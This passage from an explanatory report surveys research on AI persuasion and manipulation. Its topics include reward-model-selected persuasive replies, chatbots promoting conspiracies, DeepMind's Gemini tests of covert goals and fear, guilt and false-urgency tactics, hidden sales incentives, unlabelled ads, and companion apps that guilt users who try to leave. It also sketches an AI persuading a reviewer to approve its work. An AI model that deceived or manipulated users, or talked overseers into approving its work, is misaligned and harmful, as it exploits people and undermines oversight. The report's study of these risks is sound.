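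Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, instead of which reply a rater would prefer. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies differ less from one another.

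The size of a model mattered less than its later training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training predicted a gain of 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive model that lacks the large companies' safeguards.

The 2026 experiments give the best evidence on why AI did better than people. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89%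 of the variation in persuasive effect.

Shorter, slower replies differ from long, fast ones in more than the number of facts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer by changing one feature at a time in conversations where an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. The AI had much less effect when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, it reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Replies of half the usual length very probably kept at least half the effect. Longer replies seem to help mainly because they have room for more evidence.

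### When the evidence is wrong

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But the instructions that made the strongest models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Instructions to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5. Choosing replies with the reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

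Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims look more like a by-product of having to produce so many claims than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims did not put people off either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

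A chatbot can also promote falsehoods on purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on which side they argued. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against.

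Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for one did. When a model had argued for one, a later correction could reverse the effect. Models told to give only accurate information were far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

Much of the influence in these experiments therefore comes from apparent evidence. This is rational persuasion if the claims are true and representative, and manipulation on most definitions if they are false or slanted. The person in the conversation can hardly tell which it is, because nobody checks 37 claims in fifteen minutes. Measuring accuracy is not enough to distinguish them either, because most of these chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, and facts can be one-sided, as in the heater example.

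### Personalisation

Many people have feared that AI would persuade by exploiting what it knows about each individual. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political advertising, made this idea notorious. Such targeting is based on the assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). Researchers dispute how far this is true, though most agree that targeting has some effect.

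Experiments conflict on whether tailoring AI-written political messages to people makes them more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated the messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology. People were also willing to give more to politicians who used matching messages, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were (a standard deviation measures how widely people in the sample differ). But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

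In the much larger 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalise a model's replies. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations together with personal data such as age and party, and trained a reward model to choose replies suited to the individual. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point.

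The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked people to judge messages and say what they would give, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion. A conversation is also somewhat personal even when the chatbot has no data about the person, because it answers the objections that person raises. A profile may add little to that, although it could still help a campaign decide whom to contact. These results do not cover a chatbot that has talked with someone for years, because the experiments used only a few answers to a questionnaire.

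### How long the effects last

In one of the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the American election study, about a third did. Both effects were long-lasting by the standards of persuasion research.

In the longest follow-up, most of the effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AI systems, debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

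Some of the effect lasted a long time, which suggests that people had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect of a single conversation clearly fades, and no one knows whether repeated conversations would sustain it or add to it.

### Covert argument in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure under more natural conditions by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up on its own. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

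Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people giving a particular answer. The 21 points are therefore not comparable with the 9 or 13 points by which other experiments moved average ratings. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

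This is the best evidence so far on covert political persuasion in ordinary use, but it does not show that hidden arguments are weak in themselves. The chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, so someone who rarely discusses economic policy with a chatbot would have seen few of its arguments. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more effect, or users might notice what it was doing. Even a one-point effect could change a close election if a company pushed all its users in the same direction. The chatbot in the experiment pushed people in different directions, because it argued against whatever each person already thought.

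### Attention, trust and cost

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is hardest. Researchers get participants' attention by paying them. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them, while participants in these studies usually heard one side at length.

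Reports from the 2026 midterm elections in the United States fit this view. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that rate, 17 of every 1,000 people contacted would reply. Even if each of the 17 moved by 13 points, as people did in the laboratory, the average opinion of the 1,000 would move by only about 0.2 points.

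Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Political campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of this, did worse than the polls had predicted. But this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations, polls go wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. He also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns reached a large real audience. Because most of those campaigns failed to get people's attention, they provide little evidence about how AI affects people who engage with it.

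People may also resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK considered political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its aim was to persuade. But the effect of a warning varies. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on belief in conspiracies. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), first showing people a card with the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues. Seeing the instructions may help more than a general warning, or people may discount arguments about policy more readily than evidence about a conspiracy. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they differ in both the warning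 and the topic.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, turned the attention problem into a calculation of cost. They distinguish two steps in persuasion: a voter first has to receive a message and then has to accept it. In simplified form,

cost per persuaded voter = cost of contacting one voter / (share who receive the message × share of those who accept it)

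If it costs 10 cents to invite someone to a chat, 2% of people accept, and one in ten of those changes their mind, each persuaded voter costs $0.10 / (0.02 × 0.1) = $50. Making the chatbot twice as convincing would halve that cost, but so would getting twice as many people to accept the invitation. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for language models, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign but would not transform campaigning. The estimates date from early 2025 and depend on a simulation of how many voters a campaign could get to take part.

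### Could an AI system persuade anyone of anything?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If this means doing better than the best available humans in a text conversation, AI systems have reached it. But some people fear a much stronger ability, that of persuading almost anyone of almost anything. One can set out the argument for expecting it in five premises:

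1. AI systems will become much more persuasive as they become more capable.
2. For almost any person and any claim, there is something that would convince that person if they heard it.
3. A sufficiently capable system could work out what that is.
4. The system could keep the person's attention and trust for long enough to say it.
5. Nothing else the person hears would undo the effect before they acted on it.

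AI has so far become more persuasive as it has become more capable, but much of its lead over people comes from how much it writes. That advantage can grow only so far, because people can read only so much and replies already appear in under a second. If the 2025 trend continued, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add less than 5 points. The trend might not hold, however, if a future system found a better method of persuasion.

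The claim that anyone can be persuaded with the right words has the least evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication in which psychology sets hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. Their chatbots also argued for policies that a fair number of people already supported, which is very different from convincing someone of something that contradicts their own experience. However, 48% of the people who opposed a policy at the start of the 2026 experiments supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Initial opposition is apparently not a great barrier, although someone who moves only from 45 to 55 on the scale also counts as a convert.

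To choose the right words for each person, a system would need to know how people differ in what persuades them. The tiny gains from personalisation suggest either that these differences are small or that today's models cannot use them, and only the models' ability is likely to change. Learning from results looks more promising for a would-be persuader. The reward model in the 2025 experiments could only choose among 12 to 20 replies written by another model, and Hackenburg and colleagues think its gains probably understate what the method can do. They did not use reinforcement learning to change how the model writing the replies argued over many conversations.

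The low reply rates to campaign messages are evidence against assuming that a system could hold people's attention. They matter less for chatbots that people choose to consult, as hundreds of millions do every week. The result of Velez and colleagues is a better objection there, because their chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and still had little effect. That chatbot avoided pressing its case, but a system that pressed harder would risk losing the trust that made people use it.

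Competing messages and time weaken persuasion considerably. This matters a lot in elections, because campaigns last for months and both sides can use AI. It matters less for decisions that people carry out at once. In the donation experiment, the effect on giving had disappeared by the follow-up, but the charity kept the money. Similarly, persuasion has to last only a few minutes to get someone to transfer money to a fraudster or a reviewer to approve an AI system's work.

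A system could also do great harm without being able to persuade almost everyone of almost anything. In one scenario that Tadepalli describes, an AI system that cannot yet act in the world by itself convinces humans to act for it. It would need to persuade only a few people with the right access, on a single matter. The average shift among thousands of survey participants is a poor guide to how far the most susceptible of them would go.

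## AI given a hidden goal by the people who run it

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued openly for one side. A company that runs a chatbot can also give it a covert goal, one that nobody tells the user about. The chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor is one example, and a companion app instructed to keep lonely people talking would be another. Because somebody has chosen the influence in such cases, it is easier to study and, in principle, to forbid.

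### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest test comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the US finance study, for instance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

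- One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as getting people to put more money into the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The control group did not talk to an AI at all. They turned over cards with information about the topic.

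The cards were also one-sided. In the finance studies they resembled analysts' opinions and favoured one of the funds. Because the control group read these cards, the experiment measures what a conversation adds to the effect of biased reading material. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbots with no persuasion, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake a small bonus on their chosen investments, and in the health studies, they could give up some of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious.

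Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who talk to the model switch sides, compared with 25 of every 100 who read the cards. The odds of switching are 40/60 in one group and 25/75 in the other, so

odds ratio = (40/60) / (25/75) = 2

A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation made no difference.

The model had its strongest effects in finance. With or without instructions to manipulate, it did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, getting them to switch sides and getting them to stake money. In public policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards, but had no detectable effect on donations. The effects were weakest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The health cards looked like reviews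 from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, they were more willing to commit money, even though the experiment strengthened their opinions less. A company that tests its model only on Americans could easily misjudge the model's effects in other countries.

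### Counting tactics and measuring results

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, which they took from El-Sayed and colleagues. The tactics include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, maligning other groups and making people doubt their own perception. The researchers used a second language model to detect these tactics in every reply from the policy studies. They left out finance and health because they had checked the second model's judgments against human judgments only on policy conversations.

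The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The lower figure is more troubling for a company that gives its chatbot a sales target and assumes it will behave decently. But that figure may include some fair replies, since an appeal to fear can also be a reasonable warning about a real danger.

The model used these tactics more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate, but the results were mostly the same. In public policy, the two versions of the model did equally well on every measure. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions in finance and at getting people to switch sides in health.

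People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made people distrust their surroundings. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because a model may try guilt when the person is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the tactic and the poor result. The researchers also tested many such correlations without correcting for their number, so a few may be due to chance.

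Propensity (how often a system uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people change as a result) therefore need separate measurements. One version of Gemini used these tactics more than three times as often as the other, but there was little difference in how much they changed people's minds. A developer who measured only changes of mind would miss that one version tried much more often to frighten people or make them feel guilty. So training a model to use fewer of these tactics may not make it any less influential.

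*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University in which 1,035 people in the UK and the US asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts, but the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models asked to predict the change in belief directly did better. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation.

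The DeepMind experiments cannot show how much difference hiding the goal makes, because both versions of the model had a covert goal and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or to one that disclosed its goal. The experiments also cannot separate people who were tricked from people who heard a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy. Each participant had one text conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the results may not apply to a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for months. The researchers list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need study.

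### Hidden incentives in personal advice

A smaller trial did include a neutral chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations and rate four options before and after talking to GPT-4o. Some participants chose a product, such as a fitness tracker. One option suited the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, one that cost too much, and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants dealt with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the bad options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

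The neutral chatbot had instructions to act in the user's interest. Under its instructions, a manipulative chatbot would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. A second manipulative chatbot had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option after the conversation.

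| Change of preference | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two numbers in the top row, which would make the effect somewhat smaller but still large.

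The list of strategies made no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough by itself, but this goes slightly beyond their evidence. Even the simpler manipulative chatbot had information about the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with them. The DeepMind experiments are a better test because one version of Gemini had a goal but no such instructions. Their results mostly support the conclusion.

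Few people noticed that the chatbots were manipulating them. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative version considered it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative version mentioned signs that it had ulterior motives, as did 29% of those whose chatbot had the list of strategies. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of either group did. The extra strategies apparently made people more suspicious of the chatbot without making it more effective.

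The choices in this trial were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants had little reason to keep their first preference. People spending their own money would probably be more careful. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is still informative, because everyone faced the same artificial choices.

### Advertising inside the answer

Commercial sponsors are the most obvious source of hidden goals. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. It identified the topic of a conversation, inferred the user's interests and personality, and randomly picked one of ten advertisers for that topic, to imitate the auctions that decide which ads appear on websites.

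The researchers divided 179 people into six groups of about 30. Two groups saw no advertising, two saw unlabelled advertising and two saw advertising with a "Sponsored" label. In each pair, one group used GPT-4o and the other used the older GPT-3.5.

Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who saw advertising noticed products or brands, but many did not realise they were advertisements. Some took the links for sources. Users of GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertising than with none. Labelling the advertising made people trust the chatbot less, but 49% of those who should have seen the label did not notice any advertising, and only a handful clicked on the label for an explanation. One participant who asked for help with a cover letter received a draft in which the applicant praised the design software Canva.

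The groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases. Their chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant. A commercial service could advertise less often, which would annoy people less and might make the ads harder to spot. The experiment is poor evidence of how much such advertising sells, but it shows that a small label may not be enough to reveal a hidden influence.

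### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they generally benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and they recorded the app's reply. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving through emotional manipulation, in an average of 37.4% of replies. PolyBuzz did so most often (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, never did so. It is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation.

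The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion grabbing the user by the arm. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they do not seem to depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers had built. When participants said goodbye, the companion gave either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants were free to leave at that point.

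| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 | 3.60 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold at most, which amounts to less than a minute and a half.

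The hint, in which the companion said it wanted to tell people one more thing before they went, worked best because it made them curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, as people wrote back to complain. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect, although a single conversation with a stranger is a weak test of guilt. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, in which 75% of people repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. Some kept reassuring the chatbot after saying that they had to go.

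These replies are open pleas, so they fit the pressure account of manipulation better than the hidden-influence one. It is uncertain whether anyone at the companies chose them. De Freitas and colleagues suspect deliberate design, and the contrast with Flourish supports that suspicion. But users create many of the characters on these apps, and a language model can pick up clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. An audit of replies cannot show which of these causes produced them. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and to think the company legally liable, so the tactics could hurt a company in the long run.

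### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI began testing it in February 2026 with American users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), annualized advertising revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, when the service had more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that by October the company had over 100,000 advertisers and offered advertising in more than 80 countries. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT's replies come with an advertisement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

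These advertisements differ from the ones Tang and colleagues tested. OpenAI says it labels them, keeps them visually separate from the answer and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google is now open to exploring inclusion of ads in Gemini app*). If this is accurate, ChatGPT has no covert goal of selling the advertisers' products. However, the company selects advertisements using the current conversation and past ones, unless the user turns personalisation off. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the advertising space.

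People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, so a chatbot could detect that someone is desperate as easily as that they are planning a holiday. OpenAI says it has controls to keep advertising out of sensitive conversations and those with emotionally vulnerable users, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Outsiders would find it hard to check either this claim or the promise that advertising does not affect the answers. A single answer recommending an advertiser's product would not prove that advertising influenced it, because the product may be the best one. Testing for influence would require comparing many answers with and without the advertiser's money, which only the company can easily do.

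Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Anthropic has kept its chatbot Claude free of ads. Microsoft shows ads in the replies of its Copilot assistant, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) notes that ads in the AI mode of its search engine, Bing, have become harder to distinguish from ordinary results. Google said in December 2025 that it had no plans to put ads in its Gemini app. The following year, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on a Google DeepMind job listing that pointed to plans for ads based on users' conversations.

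### Influence campaigns

Governments also use AI for covert influence, although in most known cases the AI writes material for people to read elsewhere. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, from May 2024, covered five operations whose accounts it had banned, including two from Russia and one from Iran. One Russian operation used OpenAI's models to write short political comments and to debug a bot that posted on the messaging app Telegram. The other used them to write social media comments in several languages and turn news articles into Facebook posts. The Iranian operation used them to write and translate long articles for a website linked to it.

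None of the five operations reached a large real audience. AI helped the operators write more, and in more languages, but they still had to find readers. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own products, so its reports may miss the more skilful ones.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 of the Act prohibits selling or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

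1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

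A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

Because of the words "or the effect", a company cannot defend itself just by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's decisions. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. It is less clear how "purposefully" in the first condition applies to a technique that a system learned in training without anyone asking for it.

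The third condition is difficult to prove for any particular person. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, about 61% of financial decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 28% after a conversation with the neutral one. So roughly half of the harmful decisions in the first group would probably have happened anyway, and we can't tell from the data which ones. The law also refers to groups of people, which may let a regulator rely on such statistics.

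The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. Suppose a chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor persuades a shopper to buy a heater that costs €30 more than an equally good one. The technique is deceptive and may well have changed her decision, but a €30 loss is hardly significant. The same is true of a companion app that keeps someone using it for another 80 seconds. According to the preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so an app that kept a vulnerable person up night after night might qualify. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Other laws, including European consumer law on misleading practices, may still cover the heater case.

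There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Under definitions like Klenk's, most salespeople are manipulators, and a ban with such large fines would be absurd if it applied to all of them. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If a chatbot with a billion users cost each of them €30, the total would be €30 billion, even though no single user lost a significant amount. They also argue that before a model is released, testers have to examine how it tries to influence people, because nobody has been harmed yet and researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to study it.

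Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the European Commission's 2021 draft. The draft banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people vulnerable because of age or disability, and only if they caused physical or psychological harm. Cohen argued that the danger of AI comes from systems that learn where an individual's judgment is weak, rather than from images flashed too quickly to notice, and that anyone can have such weaknesses. The draft treated everyone outside a few vulnerable groups as rational.

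The final law meets some of this criticism. It added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, and its preamble counts damage to financial interests as harm. But the second ban still protects only people with certain listed characteristics. A well-paid, healthy adult whom a chatbot targets in the week after a divorce may not count as vulnerable under the Act. To protect him, a regulator would have to use the first ban and prove that his ability to decide was impaired.

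### The code of practice and company thresholds

The ban applies to particular systems and uses, but the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to do this. Developers who sign the code must always examine four risks, including harmful manipulation. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model.

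The code covers manipulation that targets large populations or important decision-makers to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs. It also mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This addresses a weakness of the ban, since developers have to consider the sum of many small effects before anyone is harmed. But the code lets developers decide, within limits, how much risk is acceptable, and it does not cover small companies that build a companion app on somebody else's model.

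Some developers have their own thresholds. Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to change their beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues extend the tests behind that report.

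It is hard to tell from such tests whether a model has reached such a threshold. An odds ratio shows that a conversation about an imaginary fund worked better than a set of cards, but it does not show how much harm the model could do to real investors or voters, so somebody at the company has to judge that. The threshold also concerns what a model can do, so a model that manipulates often but ineffectively would stay below it.

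OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability and required the company to rate each new model on it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would instead address the risk through its written rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

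Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits this definition badly because a distorted election may do enormous damage without killing anyone, and no one can reliably estimate that damage in dollars. Experiments also suggest that attention and distribution limit AI persuasion more than skill does, which supports OpenAI's decision to concentrate on misuse.

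The objection is that usage rules work only where the company can see and control how its models are used. They would not help if OpenAI itself were the operator with the covert goal, or if someone stole a model. An investigation also starts only after the campaign has begun, while a test before release could have given warning. In 2025, however, OpenAI signed the European code, which requires companies to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks don't track it.

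## What happens to the values an objective leaves out

A chatbot with a covert goal works against its user because somebody chose that goal. A system can also harm people while pursuing an objective that everyone considers worthwhile, if the objective leaves out other things they value. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes his wish as an incomplete version of what he wanted.

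Economists call a milder form of the problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. At first this may lead to more good research. Later the staff publish many variations on the same paper, because the count doesn't measure whether a paper is significant or original.

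The argument that AI systems will do the same, with more force, has five steps:

1. The objective leaves out some things that people value.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
3. A system that optimises strongly moves resources to whatever the objective counts.
4. The things it does not count therefore fall as far as they can.
5. People lose more from this than they gain from the rest.

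Few people would deny that measurable objectives omit things, or that time, money and attention are limited. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, compares the result to the story of the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". People disagree about whether this leaves them worse off overall, since they do get what they asked for.

### Why uncounted attributes fall

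Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the argument into a mathematical model. A list of numbers, s₁ to s_L, describes the state of the world, and each number measures an attribute that people value. Utility, U(s), measures how good the state is for people and rises with every attribute. A second function, C(s), also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

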